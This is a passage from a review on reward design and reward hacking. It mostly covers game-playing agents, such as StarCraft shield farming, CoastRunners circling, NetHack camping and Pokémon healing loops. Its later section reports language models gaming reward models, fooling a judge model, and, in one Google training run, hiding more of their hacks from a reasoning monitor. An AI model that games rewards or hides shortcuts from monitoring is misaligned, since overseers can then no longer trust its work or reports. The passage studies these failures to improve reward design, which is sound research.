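Toubman tested each reward in four scenarios, with 150 training runs in each. Across the scenarios, the final win rate averaged 63.5% with the simple reward and 62.5% with the graded one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the spread of the results, the graded reward probably changed the win rate by less than three percentage points in either direction.

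Part of the graded reward probably could not have affected learning. The jets learned by *dynamic scripting*, a method that assembles a behaviour from a set of rules and changes the weights of those rules after each encounter. With a reward of r, Toubman's formula changes a weight by 100(r − 0.5), but never lowers it by more than 25. Every loss under the graded reward gives a reward of 0.25 or less, so it lowers the weights by exactly 25, however long the jets survived. A loss under the simple reward also lowers them by 25. The two rewards therefore differ only after a win, which raises the weights by between 25 and 50 under the graded reward and always by 50 under the simple one.

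Because of this limit, the experiment tested a bonus paid only on a win. The results suggest that a moderate bonus of this kind need not lower the win rate much. Toubman did not measure how many missiles the winners saved, so the results do not show whether the bonus led agents to save missiles. A designer would need both numbers to judge the trade-off.

A third reward did better, with a final win rate of 71.5%. It was based on the probability that each missile would destroy its target on reaching it, whether or not the missile succeeded. During training, the encounter continued after a hit so that the jets could learn from later shots. This reduced the role of luck. Under the simple reward, a well-aimed missile that happens to fail can lead to a loss, and the algorithm then weakens the rules that produced the shot.

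### Taking rewards away

Removing a reward is another way to find out what it contributes. The developers of OpenAI Five trained a small-scale agent with a reward only for the result of the game, without the usual rewards for gold, kills, health and other events. It reached a rating of 155 on TrueSkill, a scale on which random play scores 0 and a player rated 8.3 points above another wins about 80% of their games. A simple hand-written program scores about 100, so the agent beat it consistently. The agent learned more than the developers had expected.

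The agent needed far more practice than one trained with the full list of rewards. The developers noticed that it played the opening less well, though it had learned to coordinate fights later in the game. That fits the problem of delay, since the opening is furthest from the only reward.

The researchers also changed the discount factor to make the test possible. With the usual setting, a reward 45 minutes away keeps less than a millionth of its value, so the result would have had almost no influence on the agent for most of the game. With the new setting, it keeps about 44%. The comparison therefore changed both the discount factor and the rewards, and it removed about twenty rewards at once. It gives good evidence that the extra rewards sped up learning, but it gives none about the health reward in particular and doesn't show which agent would have been stronger after the months of training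 that the full system received.

*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) tested removing the terminal reward in a competitive game where agents earn 0.1 for each tile they gain and 0.5 for locking territory, plus a terminal reward of 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It reports that an agent won 87.1% of its test games without the terminal reward, compared with 77.1% with it. Discounting helps explain why the agent could do without it, since at the start of a game the final reward is worth only about 0.08, less than the reward for one tile. The rewards for tiles and territory also measure something close to what decides the game. Damage in a fight is a less direct measure of success, because an agent can deal a lot of it and still lose.

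An agent can also learn to protect its health without an explicit health reward. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a new reward setting with one from earlier work, using boss fights in the action game Hollow Knight. In the new setting, the agent earned rewards for dealing damage, and the learning algorithm treated every hit the agent took as the end of the episode, although the fight continued. The agent did better in the new setting and showed no tendency to sacrifice itself to deal more damage.

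Treating a hit as the end of the fight makes the penalty equal to the points the agent still expected to earn. An agent that expects 10 more points loses all 10, while a beginner that expects 1 loses only 1. A fixed penalty would be the same for both, and could teach the beginner to stay out of reach. The penalty also doesn't depend on how much health the agent has left, so this method suits a designer who wants the agent to avoid every hit better than one who mainly wants it to avoid defeat.

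### Extra caution in a war game

Stalling becomes more likely when both sides learn to be cautious. Wang and Soatto studied this in *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project that used a simplified version of a strategic war game from the research organisation RAND. On each of 20 turns, two players with different roles simultaneously choose how to allocate resources. They compared the game's own scoring with two altered rewards, one that penalized bad outcomes more heavily and one that penalized taking actions, while keeping the game and the training method the same as far as possible.

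With the game's own scoring as the reward, later versions of the agents steadily beat earlier ones. The attackers' Elo rating, which is based on game results, rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defenders' rose from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. With the altered rewards, the agents became passive and more games ran out of time. In several runs, both sides learned to preserve their scores instead of competing.

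A heavier loss penalty can cause this. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a timeout and −L for a loss. A player should then force a decision only if its chance of winning is above L/(1 + L). With L = 1, that threshold is 50%, so in any uneven contest one player wants to fight. With L = 2, the threshold is 67%, and if neither player's chance is above that, both prefer to let the clock run out. A designer might raise the loss penalty so that agents give up fewer wins for a health bonus, but this also makes stalling more attractive unless a timeout counts as a loss.

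Wang and Soatto instead suggest that their game already rewards caution and that the added penalties counted it twice. Their training was also fragile. An earlier version of their method improved and then collapsed, which they fixed by limiting how far the policy could drift. The passive play may therefore reflect failed training as much as the best response to the new rewards. They do not give the size of the added penalties, and they did not compare styles of play in detail because the agents trained with the altered rewards never reached a stable standard. The game also has no health bars, so the result is evidence about caution in general.

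### Wrong weights and more capable agents

*Misweighting* is when a reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by weighting health more or less than the designer wants. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether such mistakes do more harm as agents become more capable. They built nine faulty rewards for the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose control. They trained agents on each one, mainly varying the size of the neural network, and scored them on the true reward.

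In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. This happened with four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, but with only one of the four misweighted rewards. One of the four rewarded the average speed of traffic when the true goal was short journeys. Small neural networks let a car merge onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving faster but left the car's passengers stuck.

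Nine cases are too few to conclude that wrong weights are usually harmless. The Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement did not count as harmful when Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network. But when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. Someone who tests a health bonus only early in training could miss the same pattern.

Another of their Riverraid tests is closer to rewarding health. The agent was rewarded for staying alive and for shooting as little as possible, while the true measure was the game's score. More capable agents scored higher, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints, which give points. Rewarding survival worked as long as the agent had to make progress to survive, but some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, where they collected the survival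 reward without playing.

Later research supports the general concern but gives a mixed picture of capability. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that optimising a proxy too far is likely to reduce the true reward across a wide range of simulated tasks. Recent results from language models point in different directions:

- *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger coding models have a smaller gap between their scores on visible tests and on hidden ones, although even the strongest have some gap.
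- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds less hacking in larger models, but a model with 32 billion parameters still hacked its reward 11.9% of the time under the most favourable conditions.
- In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hacking rate of only 8%, while models with 7 to 8 billion reached 45 to 50%.

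A more capable model may be better both at understanding the intended task and at finding a way around it, and which effect is stronger could depend on the task. A game-playing agent trained from scratch has no prior knowledge of what its designers intended, so the results of Pan and colleagues are probably the better guide to its behavior.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varies only the size of a health-weighted terminal bonus. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment either, although one may exist. This is the main gap in the evidence, because the exchange rates calculated earlier have not been tested in trained agents.

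FightLadder would be convenient for the test because its reward already contains the bonus. *FightLadder* (2024) also describes a separate aggressiveness setting that multiplies the reward for damage dealt. The default is 3 in Street Fighter II and two other games, and 1 in the remaining two. The designers say they chose these values for practical performance. At 3, leaving aside the final bonus, an agent gains from any exchange in which it deals more than a third of the damage it takes. An experiment that varied the bonus would have to keep this setting fixed.

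Nguyen and colleagues, who used FightLadder's default reward, expected agents with low health to react more quickly by choosing shorter actions. They found no apparent relation between health and action length, and agents kept choosing long actions even when close to defeat. Since every agent had the same reward, this doesn't show whether a larger bonus would have made them more careful.

A useful experiment would train agents with several values of w, including zero, while keeping B, L and the opponents the same. It would need a discount factor high enough for the final bonus to affect early decisions, and a game in which the safest way to fight differs from the best way to win. The researchers should measure the win rate, the health left after wins, the number of timeouts and the results against unfamiliar opponents.

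Experimenters should also look at what agents do once they are losing. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes agents that received 100 points for winning and about 1 point for a full health bar, with the health reward given during play. Even so, the agents tended to use healing moves to survive longer in clearly lost positions. When an agent can no longer affect the result, its reward for winning is the same whichever move it makes, so even a very small health reward can decide what it does.

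The experiment would have to be fairly large. Reliably detecting a fall in the win rate from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 test matches per agent. Researchers also need several training runs for each value of w, because identical settings can produce agents of different strength. In small-scale tests of OpenAI Five, four runs with the same settings typically differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, enough for the stronger agent to win about 58% of games.

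## Cases in which health and damage rewards misled agents

Case reports start where the experiments above ended, with an agent already behaving oddly and someone trying to work out why. A good report gives the reward formula and describes the behaviour, so that readers can check whether the behaviour earns more reward. It cannot show how common the problem is, because people mostly write up agents that surprise them. The cause also remains somewhat uncertain unless someone changed the reward and the behaviour stopped.

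### Farming shields in StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC) sets 14 small battles against the game's built-in AI. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only its surroundings. A battle that reaches the time limit counts as a defeat. By default, the agents share a reward with three parts:

- 1 for each point of damage they deal to an enemy
- 10 for each enemy they kill
- 200 for winning the battle

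The software then scales the rewards so that a team can earn at most about 20 per battle. The benchmark also offers a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but its designers encourage using the default so that results stay comparable. The default is also more practical. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested a method called MA-Trace on all 14 battles, describes learning from the result alone as prohibitively hard in most of them.

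In six of the battles, the enemies are Protoss, one of the game's three races. Protoss units have a shield that an attacker has to remove before it can damage their health, and the shield grows back if the unit takes no damage for a while.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories, includes an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's two lead authors, of how the agents responded to this. When they had the chance to kill a Protoss unit, they instead repeatedly let it recover its shield and then attacked it again.

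The battle 3s_vs_5z shows why this earns more reward. Three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight hand to hand. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) lists a Zealot as having 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Removing all five Zealots' health and shields once therefore earns 750 for damage. The kills add 50 and the win adds 200, for a total of 1,000 before scaling. The next table follows a single Zealot's shield, and its last column shows a reward that also subtracts whatever the enemy regains.

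| Event | Damage only | Signed changes |
|---|---|---|
| The Stalkers strip the shield | +50 | +50 |
| The shield grows back | 0 | −50 |
| The Stalkers strip it again | +50 | +50 |
| The shield grows back | 0 | −50 |
| The Stalkers strip it a third time | +50 | +50 |
| Total | 150 | 50 |

When the reward counts signed changes in the shield, those changes telescope, so the total depends only on how much shield is missing at the end. A cycle therefore adds nothing if rewards are undiscounted. Rewarding only damage adds 50 for every cycle, so four cycles give as much reward as winning the battle.

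The reward per shot also gives the agents no reason to finish off a Zealot. A Stalker's shot removes 13 points of shield or 12 of health. Stripping the shield takes four shots and earns a reward of 12.5 per shot. Killing the unshielded Zealot takes nine more shots and earns 110, including the reward for the kill, or about 12.2 per shot. Only the reward of 200 for winning gives the agents a reason to end the battle.

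Discounting limits the exploit somewhat. Suppose one Zealot is left, with no shield and almost no health. Killing it now gives a reward of about 210. If the Stalkers let its shield return and strip it again before the kill, the total rises to 260 but arrives later. With the benchmark's discount factor of 0.99, and assuming all 260 points arrive at the end of the delay, waiting is better only if the cycle takes 21 decisions or fewer. With several Zealots alive, the rewards come faster because the Stalkers can shoot at one while the others recover.

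The ideal way to farm shield points is to collect them until just before the time limit and then win. This is hard for the agents because the benchmark's listed observations do not include a clock. An agent that farms for as long as it can will sometimes run out of time and lose.

### A measured case, and an unclear patch

Samvelyan's account explains the loop but includes no measurements. The MA-Trace experiments, run on the public benchmark two years after its release, provide them. MA-Trace mastered every battle except 3s_vs_5z. After a short period of training, it won that battle almost every time too, but then its win rate fell and became unstable while its average return rose quickly. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to agents keeping shielded enemies alive to collect points for damage.

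The explanation is convincing because the agents' reward rose while their win rate fell. Under this reward, a team that wins less often can earn more only by dealing more damage or killing more enemies, and it cannot kill more than five. A lack of ability doesn't explain why the agents stopped winning, because they had already learned to win this battle. They had done so without memory, which the benchmark's designers found crucial for learning to fight it.

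The fall came only with further training, as it did for the Riverraid agent of Pan and colleagues, so a shorter test would have missed it. The problem is not visible in the benchmark's own results, where the two best methods finished with median win rates of 91% and 87% on 3s_vs_5z.

The way this battle is fought probably contributed to the problem. Zealots beat Stalkers at close range, so the Stalkers can win only by shooting, running away and shooting again for at least 100 steps. The Zealots' shields have time to recover during each retreat, so a team that has learned to fight this way needs to change very little to start farming them. In battles where the enemy can shoot back, a team loses units if it keeps the enemy alive.

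A return well above the nominal maximum of 20 can be a sign that agents are exploiting regeneration. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lighter version of the benchmark, notes that the total can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. In 3s_vs_5z, each shield that the Stalkers strip a second time adds 1 point to the scaled reward. A team that isn't exploiting this may still end slightly above 20, since some shields recover while the Stalkers run, but a return of 30 would mean that the team had stripped the equivalent of ten extra shields.

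Dharna and colleagues write that the exploit was later "patched", but don't describe the change. The patch either came after the MA-Trace experiments, was absent from the version they used, or did not fully work. Later descriptions of the reward don't show which of these happened. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* uses a version of the game in which two learning teams fight each other. The damage reward in that version is never negative, so regrowth does not reduce the reward. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists the original three parts of the reward, with the same 10 for a kill and 200 for a win.

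Rewarding signed changes in enemy health and shields would remove the gain from the loop. With discounting, each cycle would even reduce the return slightly, because the penalty for regrowth comes before the next reward for damage. But in a battle like 3s_vs_5z, the Stalkers would receive negative rewards during retreats they cannot avoid. A designer could instead reward damage only when an enemy's combined health and shield reaches a new low. The agents would then get no reward for farming and no penalty for retreating, though they would need to know each enemy's previous low to predict their rewards.

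Penalising the team's own losses is a weaker remedy. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on training teams, uses an optional version of the SMAC reward that does this. By default, damage to the team's own units counts half as much as damage to the enemy. A cycle that earns 50 from a Zealot's shield would still produce a net gain if the Stalkers took less than 100 points of damage during it, and Stalkers that keep their distance take very little.

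### Letting the built-in AI fight

A second story from the same benchmark shows that agents can find exploits even without a damage reward. Jakob Foerster, another of its authors, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without reward shaping. The rewards were going up, and the team thought training was on course. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the software let them control their units. StarCraft II's own AI, which is fairly good at fighting, then took back control and won battles for them.

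The designers fixed this by changing how the software handled the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. In the published benchmark, they also replaced the team's units with copies that do not return fire on their own, to limit the help agents get from the game.

Dharna and colleagues place this episode after the shield patch, which is hard to reconcile with Foerster's statement that it happened in the first experiments. The absence of shaping matters more than the order. If the agents received nothing for damage, they were rewarded for winning, and they did win. A better formula for health or damage would not have helped, because the fault was in the software around the game. The warning sign from 3s_vs_5z would not have appeared either, since the return and the win rate would have risen together. The team found the problem only by watching the agents play.

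### Running out the clock

DIAMBRA is a platform for training agents on fighting games. In an undated forum discussion, its developer account, DIAMBRA_AIArena, described an agent that had found a sequence of moves to trick the scripted opponent and let time run out. The developer said there was "no specific reward for that" and that the agent had discovered this tactic earned more reward in the long run.

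Another participant asked whether the agent needed to pace back and forth. The developer replied that the opponent chases and kills a character that does nothing, which the company knew from using a do-nothing agent in its software tests. So the agent had learned something specific about this opponent and hadn't merely stopped playing.

The developer named neither the game nor the reward, and mentioned no change to either. Several rewards could explain the stalling, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which one the agent received. In many fighting games, the fighter with more health wins when time runs out. Under that rule, an agent rewarded only for winning should stall once it has a lead. If the reward is the change in health difference, stalling keeps the lead and earns more than fighting whenever the agent expects to lose more health than it removes. A health bonus at the end of the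 fight would also encourage stalling.

The participant called running out the clock a classic reward-function hack, and the developer agreed. But if stalling won the match and the designer wanted wins, the reward may have worked as intended, and the flaw may have been the opponent's failure to counter stalling. The developer seemed to recognize this too, suggesting that game designers could use such agents to find holes in their scripted characters. Retraining the agent with a different reward, or against an opponent that keeps attacking, would help show whether the reward or the opponent was responsible.

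### One attack, over and over

The Street Fighter II experiments by Nguyen and colleagues have a known reward and far more data. As described earlier, one of their agents won every test match against the character it had trained against and lost nearly all matches against most others. They inspected the agents' choices and found that one agent preferred a single special move at each stage of training. The preferred move changed when they continued that agent's training against a new character.

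The study varied how long an agent holds each action but kept the reward the same. The table shows the four agents that held every action for a fixed length of time. The third column averages results over eleven characters that the agents had not faced in training, with 20 matches against each. The values in the last column rest on the same assumption as before, that the discount factor of 0.94 applies once per decision.

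| Frames per action | Wins against the training character | Wins against unfamiliar characters | Value a reward keeps after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 14% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 89% | 11% | 1% |
| 16 | 100% | 7% | 10% |
| 60 | 100% | 10% | 54% |

An agent that acts once a second won all 100 matches against the training character. Such an agent would be hopeless against a good human player, so this result is strong evidence that the opponent was weak. Nguyen and colleagues also found that an agent trained from scratch could reach a 100% win rate against any of the other characters, so each scripted fighter probably has its own weakness. Training an existing agent further was less reliable than starting again. After another 2 million steps against one new character at a time, its win rate ranged from 5% to 100%, although this training was shorter and used smaller updates than the original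 10 million steps.

Changing the reward would probably not have stopped the agent from repeating one attack. A larger health bonus, for instance, might only have led it to repeat an even safer attack against the same opponent. Varying the opponents addresses the problem more directly.

One agent received the same reward as the others but had to hold each action for a random number of frames between 4 and 16. It won only 80% of its matches against the training character but averaged 33% against the unfamiliar ones, more than any of the fixed-length agents. A tactic that depends on exact timing is harder to repeat when the timing keeps changing, which may have forced this agent to learn something more general.

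The reward may still have played some part, through the discount factor. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the success of long actions to the smaller number of decisions, which makes exploration and credit assignment easier. But with fewer decisions before the end of the match, the health-weighted final bonus is also discounted less, as the last column of the table shows. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a stronger final bonus from the advantage of making fewer decisions. Adjusting the discount factor so that rewards are discounted at the same rate per second for every agent would remove this confound.

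An older study also suggests that the opponents contributed to the repetition. Graepel and colleagues reported in 2004 that some of their Tao Feng agents had found simple, repetitive patterns that exploited gaps in the game's rule-based AI. The Tao Feng rewards had no final bonus, but agents in both games ended up repeating themselves against scripted fighters.

### Timid agents

The earlier calculations suggest that a large bonus for winning with health left should make an agent too cautious, but a limited search found no first-hand report of such a bonus causing this. The closest case in a fighting game is the defensive Tao Feng agent described earlier, but it trained without a terminal bonus, and its designers blamed its defensiveness on too little exploration.

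*UneVEn* describes a way in which penalties can make whole teams timid. Consider two agents that must act together to catch their prey. They share a reward of r if both try, lose p if only one tries, and get nothing if neither does. Early in training, suppose each tries a third of the time. The expected rewards for one of them are:

- trying: r/3 − 2p/3
- not trying: −p/3

Not trying is better whenever p is greater than r. As each agent tries less often, trying looks worse to the other, and both can settle on doing nothing, although they would earn more by catching the prey together. This is called *relative overgeneralization*. An agent judges an action by how it turns out with clumsy partners. If the partner tried more than half the time, no penalty would be large enough to cause this.

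In a harder version, where at least three of eight agents had to act at once, a much smaller penalty was enough to cause failures. One standard training method began to fail when the penalty was somewhere between 0.4% and 0.8% of the reward for a catch.

An attack in a team battle has a similar structure, because a unit that advances alone takes damage for little gain. *UneVEn* therefore treats the SMAC battles as more prone to the problem when the team's own losses count as much as the enemy's, instead of the default of half as much. But *UneVEn* also cites work from 2020 in which penalising the team's own losses improved performance.

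A health bonus given only for a win should cause less of this early in training, because a team that rarely wins has little bonus to lose by attacking.

Damage rewards are therefore better documented as causes of failure than terminal health bonuses, probably in part because they fail more dramatically. An agent can collect a damage reward many times in one match, so it can exploit a loophole repeatedly, in a loop that anyone watching will notice. A terminal bonus comes once and adds at most w, which rules out loops. The difference in evidence also reflects what people notice and report. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories of AI that surprised its creators, and a fighter that wins 75% of its matches with plenty of health left, when it could have won 80%, surprises nobody. If it was cautious from the start, its win rate never falls during training either, and its designers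 would have to train a second agent without the bonus to find out how much caution had lowered the win rate.

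## Cases with other proxy rewards, from games to language models

Loops like the StarCraft agents' shield farming also appear in games where the reward has nothing to do with health. In other cases, agents settled for something easier than the goal, or collected rewards for details the designer never meant to reward. A health-weighted terminal bonus has some of these problems but not others.

### Circling for targets in CoastRunners

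Most players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on this score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It steered in a large circle, timed to hit each target as it came back, even though the boat kept catching fire and crashing into others. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

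This proxy failed because the agent could collect it repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. If the reward had been based on a potential equal to the number of targets currently knocked down, the agent would have gained 3 points on each lap and lost 3 when the targets reappeared, so circling would have earned nothing, ignoring discounting. But that change alone would not have made the agent race, because the original reward included nothing for finishing.

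The designers would have needed to add a reward for finishing, and its size would have depended on the length of the game. If the average human score is 100, circling earns 120. Ignoring discounting, the bonus must then exceed 20 for a boat that races as well as the average human to score more by finishing. If the game let the boat circle for twice as long, circling would earn about 240 and the bonus would have to exceed 140. No fixed bonus is large enough if the agent can collect the other reward indefinitely.

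### Camping in NetHack

In the 1987 game NetHack, a character descends through a randomly generated dungeon, retrieves an amulet and carries it back to the surface. Players call this *ascension*, and very few games end in it. Players score points much sooner, by killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that ranked its 631 submissions by number of ascensions, then by median score. No agent came close to ascending, so the median score decided the result.

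Many teams did well by staying near the top of the dungeon, where a weak character is safer, and collecting points there. Dharna and colleagues describe this as something the agents learned, but the organisers' report describes some of it as intentional restriction by the teams. The signs of this are clearest in two entries from the neural network track. One of them, which won the track, used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for exploring, so a person probably decided that it should stay near the top.

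Using the median encouraged this. Every agent had to play a rotating set of characters, some much weaker than others, and a higher score in a game already above the median does not raise the median. Teams therefore gained most by keeping their weak characters alive. Some agents ended their games early after passing a certain score, to avoid using up the available time.

The score failed as a proxy because it was easier to obtain than the goal. Giving ascension more weight would not have helped, since a single ascension already counted for more than any score. Each final evaluation ran 4,096 games, so an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ascending would have ascended about four times. When a goal is this far out of reach, increasing its reward has no effect, and the ranking depends on whatever else is counted.

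Among human players, the score is a reasonable measure of skill. Hambro and colleagues found that games ending in ascension average about 7 million points, based on a sample of 20,000. The winning agent's median was 5,300. But a measure that separates experts from beginners can still be a poor guide for a beginner trying to improve. Remaining health may have the same weakness. Strong fighters may tend to finish with more health, but a weak agent that learns to protect its health is not necessarily learning to fight well.

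### Flowers and endless battles in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a 1996 adventure game in which the player explores a large map and trains a team of creatures to fight. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it achieves anything important, so designers often reward exploration. Peter Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues reproduce, began with a reward for novelty. The software saved shrunken screenshots and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen did not closely match any of them.

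At first this worked, and the agent quickly left the room where the game begins. But then it stayed in one part of the starting town, with animated water, flowers and people walking around. The movement kept producing screens that the software had not stored, so standing there earned more reward than walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty until the animations no longer counted, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

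Here the proxy rewarded screens that were new for reasons unrelated to exploration. The problem was easy to fix because reaching a new place usually changes the screen more than a moving flower does. If the two had changed it by similar amounts, no threshold would have separated them.

*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), a later project with Whidden, rewarded the agent for visiting new map coordinates instead. Animations do not affect this reward, and each coordinate is rewarded only once per episode. The reward still needed the right weight. The table shows how often agents defeated Brock, the first major opponent, averaged over five training runs for each weight.

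| Reward for each new coordinate | Episodes in which the agent beat Brock |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.005 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 4% |

At the highest weight, the agents did almost nothing but explore, and they avoided battles and menus to save steps. They earned roughly 160 points per episode from new coordinates and about 33 from completing story events. This is relevant to health bonuses because a weight ten times too large ruined the agents' play even though they could not farm the reward. But a terminal health bonus is given all at once rather than in thousands of small rewards, so we can infer little from this result about what weight on health would be too large.

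Pleines and colleagues also rewarded the agent for regaining health, and this reward produced a loop. Restoring one creature from half health to full earned 1.25 points, compared with 2 for completing an event, and losing health carried no penalty. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to seek out Zubats, wild bats that live in a cave. Bulbasaur and Zubats both have a move that drains health from an opponent, so they could pass health back and forth almost endlessly while the agent collected a reward each time Bulbasaur recovered. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with about 13 times for agents that started with another creature, Squirtle, under the same reward.

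None of the Bulbasaur agents trained with the healing reward reached Cerulean City, the next major destination, but 26% did when trained without it. This is stronger evidence than most case reports, because the researchers removed the suspected cause and trained the agents again. However, without the reward, agents almost stopped visiting the centres where players heal their creatures, and most of them made less progress. Visiting a centre also sets where a player restarts after a defeat. A reward that also subtracted lost health would have left agents with no net reward from the loop, as it would have with the StarCraft shields, while still rewarding visits to a healing centre.

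### What a single payment rules out

The table compares these failures with a health bonus that the agent receives once, at the end of a match, and only if it wins.

| Why the proxy failed | Example | Can the health bonus fail in this way? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could collect it repeatedly | Targets in CoastRunners, healing in Pokémon Red | Not within a match |
| It was easier to obtain than the goal | Score in NetHack | Partly: the agent must win, but may choose a safer plan that wins less often |
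| It responded to irrelevant features | Animations in Pokémon Red | Yes |

The protection against loops works only if the match is the whole episode. In an adventure game, the agent can often choose how many battles to fight. Suppose every victory earns a reward of 1, plus up to 0.5 in proportion to remaining health. Ten easy wins at full health earn 15, while beating a difficult boss with a fifth of the health bar left earns 1.1. An agent trained on whole adventures could then do best by hunting weak opponents, even though each battle is rewarded only once. The designer could avoid this by rewarding only the first win against each opponent, or only the end of the adventure.

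Giving the health bonus only for a win removes the incentive to camp. If the agent gets the bonus however the match ends, avoiding the fight can earn more reward than fighting, as calculated earlier, and an agent that cannot yet win is in much the same position as the NetHack entries.

Irrelevant features are harder to exclude. Final health may reflect not only the opponent's strength and the style of fighting, but also a healing potion that the agent drank just before the last blow. If a fighter has 20% of its health left and its opponent can no longer hurt it, the same reward gives 1.1 for finishing immediately and 1.5 for finishing at full health. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the win to heal fully is worthwhile if it takes no more than 30 steps. This might suit a designer who needs healthy survivors, but one who meant health as a sign of skill would be rewarding potion use,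 though by no more than 0.5 a match.

### Rewards that judge text

Language models learn to predict text from large collections of writing, and developers often train them further by reinforcement learning. The reward may come from automatic tests or from a *reward model*, a second model that scores each answer as a person might. Each answer corresponds to a match in a game, and it often receives a single score at the end.

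A single score does not prevent reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues recount an early case from a 2022 blog post, in which a team at OpenAI trained a language model too long against a reward model that favoured positive text. The model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. The transition was usually sensible, but at least once the model ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Paul Christiano, who worked on the project, suggests that a weak judge of sentiment is more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding is the highest-scoring way to continue any story. The model had no loop to exploit, but it found one kind of ending that scored well whatever came before, much as a fighting agent might find one safe routine and use it against every opponent.

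A case from 2026 concerns a penalty. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

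- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, the model used about four times as many unmentioned hacks at the end as at the beginning. It still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so the penalty had not made it hide them consistently. But anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

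In a comparable Google run, whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the model's thoughts, and the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout training. This supports the idea that penalising the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking in the first run. It does not show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because the quoted passage gives no corresponding figure for the second run. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

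This proxy failed in the same way as the NetHack score. Not mentioning a shortcut is easier than solving the problem without one, and the penalty did not distinguish the two. A health bonus is safer in this respect if the software reads health directly from the game, because a fighter can avoid damage or heal it but cannot earn the bonus by failing to report it.

Software can also record a success in a game when the agent hasn't completed the task. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent from 2024 whose task was to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the NetHack dungeon. It trained with an additional reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. Its 40% success rate surprised its developers until they saw that it was staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes monsters change their appearance at random,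 so eventually one beside the agent looked like the Oracle and the software recorded a success.

A language model that judges another model's work can also be misled. ACES, a system from 2024, asked one model to write programming puzzles that required particular skills and a second model to label the skills each puzzle actually needed. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments to simple code that described impressive skills the code didn't use, and the second model copied those claims into its labels. The developers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model, which, as with the Pokémon screenshots, stopped the measurement from responding to something irrelevant.

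### What a collection of failures can show

Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models "supercharge" the failures seen in older systems. The Oracle agent partly supports this, because earlier methods had not found the trick with the mould. Another of their cases complicates the claim. A Minecraft agent that had first learned from videos of human play found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and collected the reward. A version that had learned only from the opening minutes of human games did not do this. The developers think it understood ordinary crafting better, so in this case better prior knowledge may have prevented the hack. The studies of model size discussed earlier, beginning with the one by Pan and colleagues, also have mixed results.

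The collection cannot show how often such surprises happen, because it contains only surprises. Of its 26 stories, 16 are newly told by the researchers involved, and most of its other material comes from interviews, blog posts and papers. Nobody knows how many other training runs the same researchers carried out without incident. Dharna and colleagues also left out most staged tests, in which researchers deliberately tempt a model to misbehave. This makes their cases more natural, but the number of attempts is often known for staged tests.

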